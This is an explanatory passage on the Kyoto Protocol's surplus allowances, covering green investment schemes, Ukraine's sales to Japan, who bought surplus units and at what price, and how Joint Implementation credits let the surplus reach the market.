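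The right comparison also depends on who is deciding and when. For the negotiators in 1997, all three outcomes were still possible. A government deciding in 2009 whether to buy Ukrainian allowances faced fixed targets and a treaty already in force, so the first row was the relevant one. It could still worry that refusing to buy would break faith with the sellers, who had joined expecting a market, and make them harder to recruit to a later agreement.

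Comparing the sales with having no treaty also leaves out anything the treaty achieved beyond its effect on emissions in the first period. According to Woerdman, several members of the European Parliament said that the risk that Russia would reject the treaty had sped up the law creating the EU's carbon market, because an early agreement would show Russia that it could still find buyers in Europe. However, the EU then barred companies from using Russia's allowances in that market.

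## Green investment schemes as a condition of sale

A government that wanted cheap allowances but feared criticism for buying hot air could instead make the seller promise to spend the money on cutting emissions or on other environmental work. This is usually called a green investment scheme (GIS), and the spending became known as "greening". If a scheme worked perfectly, a new cut in the seller's country would match the buyer's extra emissions, and the sale would have the same effect as ordinary emissions trading.

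### From Marrakesh to the first sales

Russia supported the idea early and, according to Aldrich and Koerner, helped to shape the schemes in 2001, when governments were finalising Kyoto's rules at Marrakesh. It had an obvious motive, since a promise to spend the money well might attract buyers who would otherwise stay away. But the governments never made greening compulsory. Kyoto's rules covered the transfer of the units and left the seller free to spend the money as it liked.

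An early essay from Resources for the Future, an American research institute, argued for earmarking the proceeds of surplus sales in Poland and Ukraine. The sales could raise billions of dollars, enough to pay for lasting changes in how these countries used energy. The essay also called for local experts and the public to have a say, because a small circle of officials and specialists was planning how to spend very large sums.

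Most of the pressure for green investment schemes (GIS) came from buyers. *Green investment schemes* (Sharmina, Tuerk and colleagues, 2009) reports that Japan and most of the older EU members had said they did not intend to comply by buying surplus AAUs that represented no real emission reductions. By 2006, potential buyers had told the World Bank that they could win support at home for the purchases only if the money went to projects with a clear environmental benefit. The paper describes a GIS as "a self-imposed binding commitment" by the seller to meet the buyer's conditions. Each pair of governments therefore had to work out its own terms.

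Hungary was first. Its parliament passed a GIS law in June 2007, and the detailed rules were ready by the end of that year. Hungary announced the sale of 2 million AAUs to Belgium in September 2008 and another 6 million to Spain in November. According to Sharmina and colleagues, the deals made public that autumn sold for more than €10 per unit, so Hungary probably earned over €80 million from these two sales. They came seven years after Marrakesh and only four years before the commitment period ended.

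### How a scheme worked

The World Bank drew up a detailed design for a green investment scheme in Ukraine in 2006, at the Ukrainian government's request. The Bank had an interest in the outcome because it managed carbon funds that might buy Ukraine's AAUs, and it disclosed this in the report.

A seller first needed a law or decree authorising someone to sell. No Ukrainian agency had that power in 2006. The Bank thought government decrees would be enough for simple sales between states, but that a lasting scheme with private recipients needed a formal law. In February 2008 Ukraine's cabinet issued a regulation on how officials should consider, approve and carry out green investment projects, according to a presentation published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

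The two governments then had to agree a contract. They could sign a treaty, which would have the force of law and survive a change of government, but ratifying one might take years. An ordinary contract was quicker, though a later government could more easily walk away from it and risk only the cost of arbitration. Either way, the contract would fix the number of units, the price, the greening projects, the reports the seller owed and the penalty for default. It also had to settle the order in which things happened, and the Bank considered four possibilities:

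- The buyer pays on signing, and the units and the greening come later.
- The buyer pays when the units arrive, before the greening.
- The buyer pays only after receiving the units and seeing the greening finished.
- Units and payments move in instalments as the greening reaches agreed milestones, with the last units delivered before the work is complete.

The third protects the buyer best, but the seller has to borrow to pay for the projects. The Bank recommended the fourth, perhaps with part of the money paid in advance. Japan and Ukraine agreed to write a guideline for their scheme together and to settle payment separately, according to a document published by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Ukraine still had Japanese money to spend years after it sold the units, so the payment evidently came well before the greening.

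Once the money arrived, the seller had to keep it apart from general spending. The Bank found no good way to do this in Ukraine. Buyers would probably have preferred an independent fund, but that conflicted with a reform to bring all public money into one budget. Ukraine also had about 9,900 regional and local environmental funds, but a Danish consultancy found in 2001 that the regional ones spent some of their money on other things. The Bank settled on an earmarked account inside the state budget. It warned that this was also risky, because parliament approved spending one year at a time and funding shortages had left other long programmes unfinished. It considered Ukraine's treasury and audit systems sound but saw serious risks in public procurement.

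Choosing projects raised the problem of "additionality", meaning whether a cut would have happened without the money. The Bank noted that if a project is viable anyway, the grant is a windfall for its owner. Yet some viable projects stall because nobody can pay the upfront cost. Insulating old buildings was the classic case. Sharmina and colleagues say that buildings offered as much cost-effective potential for cutting emissions in the region as all other sectors combined, but existing policies and carbon markets had done little to use it. Officials would have found it hard to tell which owners needed a grant and which would have insulated anyway.

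Monitoring and audit came next. Hungary planned to measure savings from large projects using an international standard, ISO 14064, and relied on calculations, desk reviews and random checks for small ones. Sharmina and colleagues, like the World Bank, advised against copying the strict procedures of Joint Implementation (JI), Kyoto's scheme for crediting individual projects in countries with caps, because checking every block of flats that closely would cost too much.

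Finally, the contract needed a remedy in case the seller did not spend the money as agreed. Japan's deal with Ukraine required Ukraine to return any money it had not used. This kind of clause protected the buyer's taxpayers but did little for the climate, because a greened AAU counted towards compliance like any other, whether or not the seller kept its promise. If a scheme failed and the seller repaid the money, the buyer could still emit the extra tonnes and had paid less for them.

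One way around this was to promise units to projects that would reduce emissions and let the project owners sell the units. New Zealand had done this through tenders in 2003 and 2004. The World Bank considered a version for Ukraine in which owners would receive units only after finishing the work, so every unit sold would have corresponded to a completed project. But small owners would have found it hard to get a fair price from foreign governments for a few thousand units each.

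### Hard and soft greening

"Hard" greening pays for projects with a measurable effect on emissions, such as a new boiler or better insulation. "Soft" greening pays for things like training, education and public awareness. Aldrich and Koerner use "soft" a little more broadly, to include loan guarantees and general efficiency programmes whose savings are difficult to verify.

Soft greening may be worthwhile. The World Bank suggested using the money to help poor households cope with higher energy prices. That could make it politically possible to end energy subsidies, which might save more than installing new boilers, though nobody could have proved it. Sharmina and colleagues also warn that money for soft measures is easier to misuse. Ukraine planned to spend a quarter of its revenue on soft measures after 2009. Hungary was the only country in their comparison that ruled them out.

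### The greening ratio

The greening ratio is the number of tonnes of emissions cut with the proceeds divided by the number of AAUs sold. Suppose a country sells one million AAUs at €10 each and spends the €10 million on insulation, which costs €40 for every tonne cut by the end of 2012. The insulation cuts 250,000 tonnes, so the ratio is 0.25. When the proceeds pay the full cost of the work, the ratio is the price of an AAU divided by the cost of cutting a tonne.

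The seller can report a much higher ratio for the same spending. It might put the €10 million into a €40 million programme and claim all the savings. Or it might count savings up to 2020 instead of 2012, since insulation lasts for decades. If the work saves energy for four years up to 2012, counting the next eight years as well triples the total.

| What the seller counts | Tonnes saved | Greening ratio |
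|---|---|---|
| Savings bought with the €10 million, to 2012 | 250,000 | 0.25 |
| Savings bought with the €10 million, to 2020 | 750,000 | 0.75 |
| All savings from the €40 million programme, to 2012 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The savings in the second row are real, although most come after the period in which the buyer used its allowances. Whether the savings in the third row are also real depends on what the funders of the other €30 million would have done without the grant. If the programme could not have gone ahead, the seller can fairly claim the whole million tonnes. If the other funders would have paid for three quarters of the work anyway, the grant saved only 250,000 tonnes. If they would have paid for all of it, the grant saved nothing.

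Sharmina and colleagues argue that it could backfire if buyers insisted on a ratio of 1. If a project has to save a tonne by 2012 for every AAU sold, with no other funding, only investments that pay for themselves quickly will qualify. In the example, those are cuts costing no more than €10 a tonne, and many owners would make them anyway. Projects could therefore meet a strict ratio and still achieve little. Hungary's first deal allowed it to count some long-lasting savings until 2020, which seems a sensible solution as long as nobody claims that the savings came earlier.

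Sharmina and colleagues found that, in practice, most buyers and sellers did not specify a ratio in their contracts. Buyers usually received a list of projects, with no promise of a particular number of tonnes.

In the earlier two-country example, the seller emitted 60, and its sale of 20 allowances raised total emissions from 160 to 180. With a greening ratio of 1, the seller would cut its emissions by 20 and bring the total back to 160. With a ratio of 0.25 it would cut 5, and the total would be 175.

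Even a real cut may be offset elsewhere, because it frees allowances that the seller can sell. After selling 20 allowances and cutting emissions by 5, the seller has 80 allowances and emits 55, so it has 25 to spare instead of 20. If it sells the extra 5, the buyer can emit 5 more and the greening achieves nothing. To prevent this, the seller would have to cancel the allowances that greening frees. This was probably a small problem before 2012, because so many surplus AAUs were already on offer, but it would matter in a tighter market.

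### What the sellers set up

Sharmina and colleagues compared the schemes at the end of 2008, when governments had made few sales and spent little of the money, so their comparison describes what each government planned.

| Seller | Expected sales, 2008–2012 | Greening | Where the money would go | Checks on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | up to 50 million AAUs | hard only | special account at the environment ministry | ISO standard for large projects, random checks on small ones |
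| Latvia | up to 30 million | hard and soft | treasury account, then climate projects | financial audit and assessment of results |
| Czech Republic | up to 100 million | hard and soft | environment ministry account outside the state budget | yearly report, probably with checks by a national fund |
| Ukraine | 100 million to 1.2 billion | hard and soft | special account inside the state budget | plan proposed by each recipient, no detailed rules yet |

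Hungary and Latvia had the most developed schemes, and both planned to have international auditors examine them every year. Only Hungary seriously tried to ensure additionality, by limiting payments to work that went beyond standard practice or legal requirements. Romania, which is not in the table, dropped additionality and did not plan to calculate emission cuts. Ukraine expected to sell by far the most but had not yet written detailed rules for monitoring.

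Estonia also chose hard greening. Aldrich and Koerner list improvements to its district heating networks, boiler houses, factories and public transport. Poland promised its buyers greening but sold AAUs before it had finished setting up a system to administer it. Slovakia and Lithuania also sold before their systems were finished. A trader reported that Poland had sold to Ireland and the World Bank at €10 per unit in December 2008.

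Hungary had the strictest rules, but even there the earmarking was not secure. After saying it would support only hard greening, the government announced that it might use AAU revenue to deal with a budget crisis. It later said it would not, but Aldrich and Koerner think the episode had already damaged Hungary's reputation for selling high-quality units. An earmarked account can stop officials from spending the money elsewhere by accident, but the government that set it up can usually change its mind, especially in a recession, and one was starting when these first sales took place.

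### Ukraine and the Japanese money

In 2009, Ukraine sold 44 million AAUs to Japan and 3 million to Spain for a total of about 4.7 billion hryvnias, according to Kyiv Post's *Tax ministry some 250 million in state funds allocated to fraudulent companies*. The contract required Ukraine to spend the money on cutting emissions, for example by making buildings more efficient. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine returns 2.5 million euros in unspent ‘green investments’ to Japan* puts the Japanese payments at €440 million over 2009 and 2010, or about €10 per unit, though the two governments never published the price.

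The first dispute began in spring 2010, soon after Viktor Yanukovych defeated Prime Minister Yulia Tymoshenko in the presidential election. Prosecutors opened a criminal case over 2.3 billion hryvnias of the proceeds, which they said her government had misused, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine investigates alleged 290m misuse by Tymoshenko government*. The new prime minister, Mykola Azarov, suggested that much of the money had gone into her election campaign. The lasting accusation was that she had spent it on pensions when Japan had paid for tree planting. The Kyiv Post puts the sum in this accusation at €320 million. The Electricity Forum's *Japan still buying Ukraine carbon permits* puts it at €380 million and reports that Tymoshenko denied misusing the money.

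She was convicted in October 2011 of abusing her power over a gas deal with Russia, not of misusing the AAU money, according to the news report *U.S. court dismisses ex-Ukrainian leader's suit against political foes*. *Ukraine to return unspent AAU cash to Japan* (Garside, 2016) says she was jailed in 2011 after accusations that included misappropriating the AAU money, which could give the impression that a court had found her guilty of it. She was freed in February 2014, when Yanukovych fell, and cleared of the charges against her. The European Union and several governments had called the cases against her politically motivated, so the pension story should be treated as an unproven allegation by her opponents.

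The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Audit of the state budget funds* doesn't settle the matter, because it examined later spending, from 2010 and 2011. It found that spending lawful, but it also found that the environment ministry had not managed the money effectively and that the commission meant to coordinate the work had not done its job. The summary of its findings does not give the tonnes of emissions the projects had cut. Still, if ministries were spending Kyoto money in 2010 and 2011, it cannot all have disappeared in 2009, unless the treasury had replaced it.

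Spending was slow whoever was in charge. Ukraine was supposed to fund more than 500 projects by the end of 2012 and missed the deadline. According to an April 2013 headline listed with Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine running late in filing report under Kyoto Protocol*, Japan and Ukraine agreed on 536 projects worth 3.8 billion hryvnias. Spending stopped completely late that year, according to The Japan Times' *Kiev races to use Kyoto pact cash* (2014). Interfax's *Japan intends to terminate cooperation with Ukraine under Kyoto Protocol* (2014) reported that Ukraine's new environment minister said in April 2014 that Japan was ready to end the agreement, which would have obliged Ukraine to return the money. Japan instead gave Ukraine another year.

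Critics said some of the money was being stolen. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Yuriy Derevyanko* (2014) reports the politician's allegation that companies linked to Yanukovych took it through inflated cost estimates and opaque tenders. Prosecutors accused Yuriy Ivanyushchenko, an ally of Yanukovych, of embezzling €16 million, but an appeals court closed the case in February 2016 because prosecutors had failed to pursue it. In December 2015, nine years after the World Bank had warned about procurement, an obscure company won a 480 million hryvnia contract for LED street lights under the government that came to power after Yanukovych. Critics said it looked like a shell company, and the government suspended the contract.

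Yanukovych's government had told Japan that all the money was spent, but an audit later found €20 million left over. Japan let Ukraine keep €15 million for energy saving and the renovation of underground trains, and asked for the other €5 million back, just over 1 per cent of what Japan had paid. Ukraine sent the first €2.5 million in February 2016. The right to a refund covered only unspent money, so Japan could not use it to recover money that Ukraine had spent badly.

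Some of the greening was also an expensive way to cut emissions. One deal supplied the police with hundreds of Toyota Prius hybrids, according to Garside. If each car cost €20,000 and saved two tonnes of CO2 a year for ten years, then at €10 per AAU it would use up the proceeds of 2,000 units to save 20 tonnes, a greening ratio of 0.01. If the police needed new cars anyway and a hybrid cost only €5,000 more than an ordinary one, the ratio would still be only 0.04. These prices and savings are made up for illustration, but the real ones would have to be very different to bring the ratio near 1.

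### Whether greening restored the cap

If a country sells surplus allowances, spending any of the revenue on green projects helps the climate more than spending it all on something else. But some sales happened only because the revenue was to be spent this way, and those sales could raise emissions.

Suppose sellers with green investment schemes sell 100 AAUs at a greening ratio of 0.25. Emissions rise by 100 tonnes in the buying countries and fall by 25 in the selling countries, a net increase of 75. Without the schemes, some buyers refuse the units and cut their own emissions or pay for genuine cuts elsewhere. If only 60 AAUs find a buyer, emissions rise by 60 tonnes, so the schemes have added 15. In general, greening lowers emissions only if the greening ratio is higher than the share of sales that depended on it, which in this case is 40 per cent. (This assumes that the unsold allowances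 would never have been used, as was likely for most of Kyoto's surplus.)

Buyers' statements suggest that the share was large. If Japan would not have bought AAUs without greening, its purchases needed a ratio close to 1 to leave emissions no higher than if it had met its target by real cuts. Ukraine very probably did not achieve that, given the delays, the alleged theft and the police cars. Hungary may well have come closer, because it chose measurable work on buildings and counted savings over a longer period.

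The contracts also suggest that buyers mainly wanted to be able to defend their purchases at home. A government trying to restore the cap would have asked for a set number of tonnes of emission cuts, but most accepted a list of projects. The World Bank expected buyers to accept even water treatment and waste management if those were the seller's priorities. Japan kept buying from Ukraine after the misuse allegations became public, and other governments bought from Poland before its scheme was ready. Voters could not easily check the terms of these deals, because Kyoto's transaction log recorded only the transfer of units between countries. Aldrich and Koerner note that someone trying to confirm that all of Japan's AAUs came with a green investment scheme would not have found the information.

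Greening probably paid for some useful work that eastern European governments would not have funded themselves, and insulation fitted in 2010 may still be saving energy now. But the buyer could use its allowances whether or not that work happened. The sale was therefore certain to loosen the cap, while the emissions cuts meant to offset this depended on the seller's good faith and competence.

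## Who bought surplus allowances, who refused, and at what price

The surplus could loosen Kyoto's cap only if somebody bought it. Governments bought few of the surplus allowances, and usually paid between €5 and €10 each. Most economic models made after the United States left in 2001 had predicted that buyers would get all the allowances they wanted for very little.

### What the models predicted

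Grubb collected estimates of the carbon price with and without the United States. In four models, the American withdrawal cut the price from $15–52 per tonne of CO2 to $5–14. In a fifth model, the new price was close to zero. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had expected about $10, but once it left out the United States and added the forest allowances from Marrakesh, the price it estimated was negligible.

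An example shows why the price could fall so far. Suppose that demand for allowances is

P = 20 − 10Q

where P is the price in euros and Q is the number of allowances in billions. Nobody buys at €20, and buyers would take 2 billion if the allowances were free. Sellers have 5 billion that they don't need and that cost nothing to produce. If many sellers compete, each would rather accept a few cents than keep allowances it has no use for, so they undercut one another until the price reaches zero. Buyers take 2 billion, the sellers earn nothing and 3 billion are left over.

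A single seller would hold most of its allowances back. Its revenue is price times quantity, or Q × (20 − 10Q), which is highest when Q is 1, so it sells 1 billion at €10 and earns €10 billion. With two sellers acting separately, the result is in between, and each sells 0.67 billion, its most profitable amount given what the other sells.

| | Allowances sold | Price | Sellers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
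| Many competing sellers | 2 billion | €0 | €0 |
| Two sellers acting separately | 1.33 billion | €6.67 | €8.9 billion |
| One seller, or a cartel | 1 billion | €10 | €10 billion |

The single seller is also better for the climate, because buyers get 1 billion fewer allowances than under competition and have to cut their emissions instead.

Two sellers could earn €5 billion each by agreeing to sell half a billion allowances each. But if one keeps to the agreement, the other can sell 0.75 billion, which lowers the price to €7.50 but raises the cheat's income to €5.6 billion. This is why cartels tend to break up. Grubb thought the central European countries were too close to the EU to join a cartel, so much depended on whether Russia and Ukraine would cooperate despite their quarrels over gas. In one model he cites, the ex-communist countries earned most, a little over $2 billion a year, by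 selling only a fifth of their surplus at about $5 to $7 a tonne. They could also save unsold allowances for a later period, so they lost less by holding back.

### Governments as buyers

Grubb doubted that a competitive market would set the price. An AAU had value only if the buyer's government was willing to count it, and its serial number showed its country of origin. A government could therefore turn down cheap Russian allowances and pay more for something it found easier to defend.

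He compared this with the oil market. Importing countries at the time accepted prices of $20 to $25 a barrel, although Saudi Arabia could probably produce oil for less than $5. Expensive oil protected their own oil companies and energy-saving investments. Governments that had begun costly climate policies at home had a similar reason not to want free carbon allowances.

Grubb therefore expected a range of prices, with "greened" AAUs selling for more than plain surplus. He thought Japan would be wary of Russia, because the two countries still disputed the Kuril Islands and none of the 20 joint climate projects Japan announced in 1998 had gone ahead. Canada seemed the most willing to treat Kyoto as a market. It might buy in bulk, perhaps for as little as $1 a tonne, though many Canadians disliked the idea of paying Russia for doing nothing.

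This explains why the price might stay above zero, but not by how much. It also assumes that governments would want enough allowances for their preferences to matter.

### What governments sold

The table lists sales for which at least one of these sources gives a volume or a price: Aldrich and Koerner, Sharmina and colleagues, Morel and Shishlov's *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), and the Ukrainian sources discussed below. Estonia's price is an average across 21 deals, which earned it €388 million in total.

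| Seller | Buyers | AAUs sold | Price per AAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Belgium, Spain | 8 million | over €10 |
| Slovakia | Interblue, a private company | 15 million | €5.05 |
| Poland | Ireland, World Bank | no figure | €10 |
| Ukraine | Japan, Spain | 47 million | about €10 |
| Estonia | Austria, Spain, Luxembourg, Japanese companies | 72.6 million | €5.34 |

Japan was by far the largest buyer. Morel and Shishlov found from its national registry that it had acquired 226 million AAUs by the end of 2013. Ukraine supplied about 44 million of these. Even if Japanese companies had bought everything Estonia sold, at least 109 million must have come from countries other than Ukraine and Estonia. Most of those were probably Czech, since Morel and Shishlov name the Czech Republic with Ukraine and Estonia as Japan's partners in green investment schemes. Some came from Hungary. Camco, a carbon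 project developer, bought Hungarian AAUs in April 2010 to resell to a Japanese firm.

Nobody seems to have kept a reliable total. A list that a United Nations programme compiled from news agencies and market analysts showed 470 million AAUs sold by September 2010. Later that month the total fell to 190 million after the compilers removed five Ukrainian deals, because they had counted three of them twice and Ukraine had cancelled the other two.

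The national registries give a much higher number, but it is for net transfers. By the end of 2013, eastern European countries had sent abroad 800 million more AAUs than they had received. Morel and Shishlov think most of these moved because of trade between companies in the EU's carbon market. Companies could not hand in AAUs there, but when one sold an EU permit to a buyer in another country, the registries also transferred an AAU to keep the national accounts matched.

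Governments therefore sold between about 240 million and 800 million AAUs. The lower figure is the sum of Japan's purchases and the few other sales that clearly went elsewhere, and the true total was probably closer to it. Even 800 million would be at most a tenth of the surplus.

### How much Ukraine sold, and whether Russia sold anything

Two sources from around the same time disagree about how many AAUs Ukraine sold. The National Ecological Centre of Ukraine's *Review of funds expenditure obtained under the international emissions trading in Ukraine* says the government sold 47 million between 2009 and 2012 for about €470 million. The Moscow Times' *More Ukraine Carbon Trade*, a short item from Bloomberg, puts sales since 2009 at more than 100 million, the most of any developed country.

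The lower figure is more believable. It matches the separate reports of 44 million AAUs for Japan and 3 million for Spain, and it is consistent with the money paid at €10 each. Part of the gap may come from another scheme, in which Ukraine gave AAUs to developers whose projects had cut emissions before 2008. Ukraine had issued 30 million of these "early" AAUs by the end of 2011, but adding them brings the total only to 77 million. Bloomberg may also have counted a deal for 100 million AAUs that Ukraine had cancelled, which the United Nations list also included at first. If 47 million is right, Ukraine sold less than half of its stated minimum of 100 million, and less than Estonia, which had a far smaller surplus.

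Russia very probably sold no AAUs. Aldrich and Koerner found no Russian sales by early 2012, and Morel and Shishlov, who had registry data up to the end of 2013, don't mention any either. They say Russia turned to credits from emission-cutting projects because the prospects for selling AAUs directly were so vague. Russia could still have sold AAUs after 2013, but by early 2014 a project credit cost about ten US cents, so it would have earned very little.

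### Private buyers in Slovakia and Ukraine

Slovakia sold its 15 million AAUs in late 2008 to Interblue, a newly created company, for €5.05 each. Poland got €10 per AAU that December, and permits in the EU's carbon market for companies cost €15 to €20. Interblue then resold the Slovak AAUs for at least €8 each.

Slovakia received about €76 million, and Interblue made at least €44 million on the resale, before any costs. At the Polish price, Slovakia would have earned €150 million. Aldrich and Koerner call the deal an example of corruption. The prices alone can't prove corruption, since a government might sell cheaply because it is in a hurry or badly advised, but it is hard to see what Slovakia gained from using a middleman when other governments were buying directly.

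Ukraine nearly did something similar on a much larger scale. BusinessGreen's *Ukrainian government in biggest ever permit sell-off* reported that the government was in advanced talks to sell more than 150 million AAUs to three companies, Nomura, Dighton Carbon and Tawhaki International. The article valued them at $3.5 billion, or about $23 each. That is well above what anyone is known to have paid for an AAU, so it probably reflects the price of EU permits rather than the terms of the deal.

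Ukraine agreed to sell 100 million AAUs to Dighton and 50 million to Tawhaki, the two largest AAU deals ever made, and then cancelled both. According to Aldrich and Koerner, it was worried about secrecy and about companies reselling the units at a profit. The head of its environmental investment agency said Ukraine would now sell only to governments. Together the two deals were more than three times as large as everything Ukraine did sell, so cancelling them substantially reduced its sales. It is less clear whether this lowered total sales, because Dighton and Tawhaki would still have needed to find governments or companies that wanted the allowances.

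### The shortfalls that did not arrive

Almost none of the demand for allowances that seemed likely in 2012 materialised outside Japan. Aldrich and Koerner projected how far each country would miss its target, assuming that emissions would stay at 2008 levels and that forests and land use would not help. They expected Australia to be 1.6 billion tonnes short, Canada about 1 billion, Japan 350 million and New Zealand 93 million, for a total of about 3 billion tonnes.

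Australia met its target because of the rules on land use. Its emissions were 3.2 per cent above the base year, within the 8 per cent increase it was allowed. Clearing forests had caused a lot of emissions in 1990, and a clause in the treaty let Australia add these to its base year, raising the total by 31.6 per cent. The forecast had assumed no help from land use, so it did not account for this increase. New Zealand also met its target because of the land-use rules.

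Canada missed its target by 728 million tonnes, but it left the treaty instead of buying allowances. It announced its withdrawal in late 2011, which took effect a year later. Its only visible purchase was 441,302 credits from projects in developing countries, less than 0.1 per cent of the shortfall.

The Canadian government said that staying in the Protocol would mean sending $14 billion to other countries. Morel and Shishlov point out that this implies a price of around $20 a tonne, and that at early 2014 prices Canada could have complied for $70 million to $80 million. That comparison is a bit unfair, because nobody in 2011 could be sure that prices would fall so far. But even at Estonia's average price, 728 million AAUs would have cost about €3.9 billion, well under half of what the government claimed. Countries like Canada could have used the surplus to comply cheaply, but Canada still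 withdrew.

### Who complied

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used final emissions data for 2008 to 2012 and found that only nine of the 36 countries that took part for the full period emitted more than their targets allowed: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was roughly 0.6 billion tonnes over the five years, about 1 per cent of all the emissions that the treaty allowed. All nine complied by using allowances or credits from elsewhere.

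The study's conclusion that every country was in compliance needs qualifying for Ukraine, which had still not retired any units in 2016. UNFCCC's *Final Compilation and Accounting Report for the first commitment period* (2016) lists the closing accounts of each country except Canada. Ukraine's are dated 31 August 2017, more than a year after all the others.

Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion of this to hot air, which they estimated from the fall in emissions in the ex-communist countries before 1997. Without hot air, the countries would still have met their joint target, but narrowly. Generous rules for forests and land use account for another 0.4 billion tonnes a year. Without both, the group would have missed its target by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year. Credits from developing countries,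 at 0.3 billion tonnes a year, could have covered that gap.

Shishlov and colleagues also calculate that the overachievement would have been 1 billion tonnes a year smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. The group's emissions would still have been comfortably below its target with the hot air counted, but well above it with the hot air excluded.

The nine countries did not strictly need hot air either. By the end of 2013, Britain had about 398 million spare units, Germany 226 million and France 175 million, together more than the nine countries' entire excess. Grubb had expected buyers to like greened AAUs best, but to prefer British and German allowances to plain eastern European surplus, because people could see the British and German surplus as the result of deliberate policy. But western governments could not be sure of their surplus until late in the period, whereas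 Estonia and Ukraine could safely sell at the start.

### Why governments bought so little

Prices suggest that few AAUs were sold mainly because buyers were not interested, rather than because sellers were holding back, as the single seller does in the example. If sellers had made AAUs scarce, AAUs should have cost about as much as other Kyoto units, but they were usually much cheaper than project credits or EU permits. Eastern European governments had also said they were willing to sell 1.9 billion AAUs, several times the number bought. Russia's absence removed the largest seller, but the others still had more than enough to meet demand.

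The American withdrawal, which came before anyone had sold an AAU, caused the largest loss of demand. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that the American and Canadian withdrawals together removed about 5 billion tonnes of net demand over the period, more than all the other causes combined.

The EU also kept AAUs out of its company market. Buyers in the 15 older member states, mostly companies, acquired more than 1 billion project credits. They would presumably have bought AAUs instead if these had been cheaper and the rules had allowed it, so the exclusion may have reduced sales of AAUs by around a billion. It was a political choice. Grubb wrote that nobody in the EU wanted to let unlimited AAUs into the market, so EU law already imposed some of the restraint that critics hoped individual governments would show.

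The recession probably cost the sellers several hundred million more. Emissions in the EU fell by 6.9 per cent between 2008 and 2009, according to Aldrich and Koerner, and the 15 older members finished the period 5.1 percentage points below their joint target. Without the recession, they might have met it only narrowly. Belgium and Ireland were among the first buyers in autumn 2008, and both ended the period with emissions below their own targets, though Belgium's registry was still slightly short of units at the end of 2013 because its companies' permit trades had moved some units abroad. Green investment schemes had just begun to produce sales when much of the need for surplus allowances disappeared. IISD's *State and Trends of the Carbon Market Report Shows Growth Despite Uncertainty* (2012) reports that the value of the AAU market was still falling in 2011.

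The effect of reputation is harder to measure. Aldrich and Koerner argue that a country that met its target by buying hot air risked criticism from environmental groups and from governments that had refused to buy any. Governments were also spending public money, which, as Sharmina and colleagues note, people expected to help the climate. Japan is the best test, since it had a real shortfall and bought steadily for years. By the end of 2013 it held 172 million project credits as well as its AAUs, even though AAUs were usually cheaper. If it bought those credits only because they looked better, sellers of surplus AAUs lost 172 million sales in their largest market.

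That is small next to 5 billion, but it leaves out any emissions that governments cut at home to avoid being seen buying hot air. Those cuts reduced the shortfall itself, so they don't appear in the trading figures. Reluctance to buy may therefore have mattered much more than Japan's purchases suggest. Canada is a poor example of this reluctance. Many Canadians did object to paying Russia, but their government left the treaty because of the cost, and leaving was unlikely to protect its reputation on climate.

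The rule that trading should be "supplemental" to action at home seems to have had almost no effect. Japan was the country it was most likely to limit, yet the 226 million AAUs Japan bought could have covered the entire gap between its emissions and its target, which was roughly 200 million tonnes over the five years.

Reluctance had a clearer effect on the price. The models were roughly right about project credits, which companies could trade freely and which cost about ten cents by 2014. AAUs were in even greater surplus, yet governments paid €5 to €10 for them in individually negotiated deals. This is close to what Grubb predicted. A buyer that cared only about compliance could have made Ukraine, Hungary and Estonia compete until the price was almost nothing. But Japan and Spain also wanted to show that their money was paying for something, which they could not have done by buying allowances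 at one cent each.

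## How the surplus reached the market as project credits

When buyers refused AAUs, sellers could still sell some of their surplus by converting AAUs into emission reduction units (ERUs), the credits for Joint Implementation (JI) projects. Ukraine and Russia sold few AAUs directly but together issued about 770 million ERUs. Most of these probably came from projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

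### Turning an AAU into an ERU

In a JI project, a factory might install equipment to destroy a waste gas. The developer estimates what emissions would have been without the project (the "baseline"), and the host state issues one ERU for each tonne saved. The buyer of an ERU can then emit one more tonne. For each ERU it issues, the host state must cancel one of its own AAUs. Otherwise the same saving would count twice, once as the ERU and once as an AAU that the host no longer needs.

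Cancelling AAUs should also make the host careful about how many ERUs it issues. Suppose a project receives 100 ERUs but cuts emissions by only 20 tonnes. The table shows what happens in two host states with 1,000 AAUs each, one with no surplus and one with a surplus of 400.

| | Host with no surplus | Host with a surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions before the project | 1,000 | 600 |
| AAUs left after issuing 100 ERUs | 900 | 900 |
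| Emissions after the project | 980 | 580 |
| Further cuts the host must make | 80 | 0 |
| Extra emissions by the buyer | 100 | 100 |
| Change in total emissions | 0 | 80 more |

The first host has to make up the missing 80 tonnes by cutting emissions elsewhere or buying units, so approving a bad project costs it money. The second host still has 320 AAUs it doesn't need. It loses nothing unless it could have sold the other 80 otherwise, and few buyers wanted them. The effect on emissions is the same as if the second host had sold 100 AAUs with a greening ratio of 0.2.

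Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) set out this reasoning in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute. They classed a host country as having a large expected surplus if its emissions from 2003 to 2007 averaged more than 20 per cent below its target. Such countries issued more than 95 per cent of all ERUs.

### Approval without outside review

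JI had two approval routes. Under Track 1, the host state set its own rules, approved the projects and issued the ERUs without international review. To use Track 1, a state had to meet much the same accounting conditions as for trading AAUs, which did not cover the quality of its projects. Under Track 2, a United Nations committee could review each project and each request for ERUs.

Track 2 was meant for states that failed the accounting conditions, but most states met them and Track 1 was cheaper, so Track 1 produced 97 per cent of all ERUs. Track 2 was not especially strict either, since the committee reviewed only nine of the 52 projects submitted to it and rejected one.

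Most host states relied on outside auditors, whom the developers chose and paid. The UN committee accredited these auditors but could not punish them for poor work under Track 1. One firm, Bureau Veritas, verified three quarters of all ERUs. In the study's sample, the researchers found the case implausible for 77 per cent of the projects Bureau Veritas had assessed, compared with 12 per cent for all other auditors. Some of that gap may be due to the kind of projects the firm took on.

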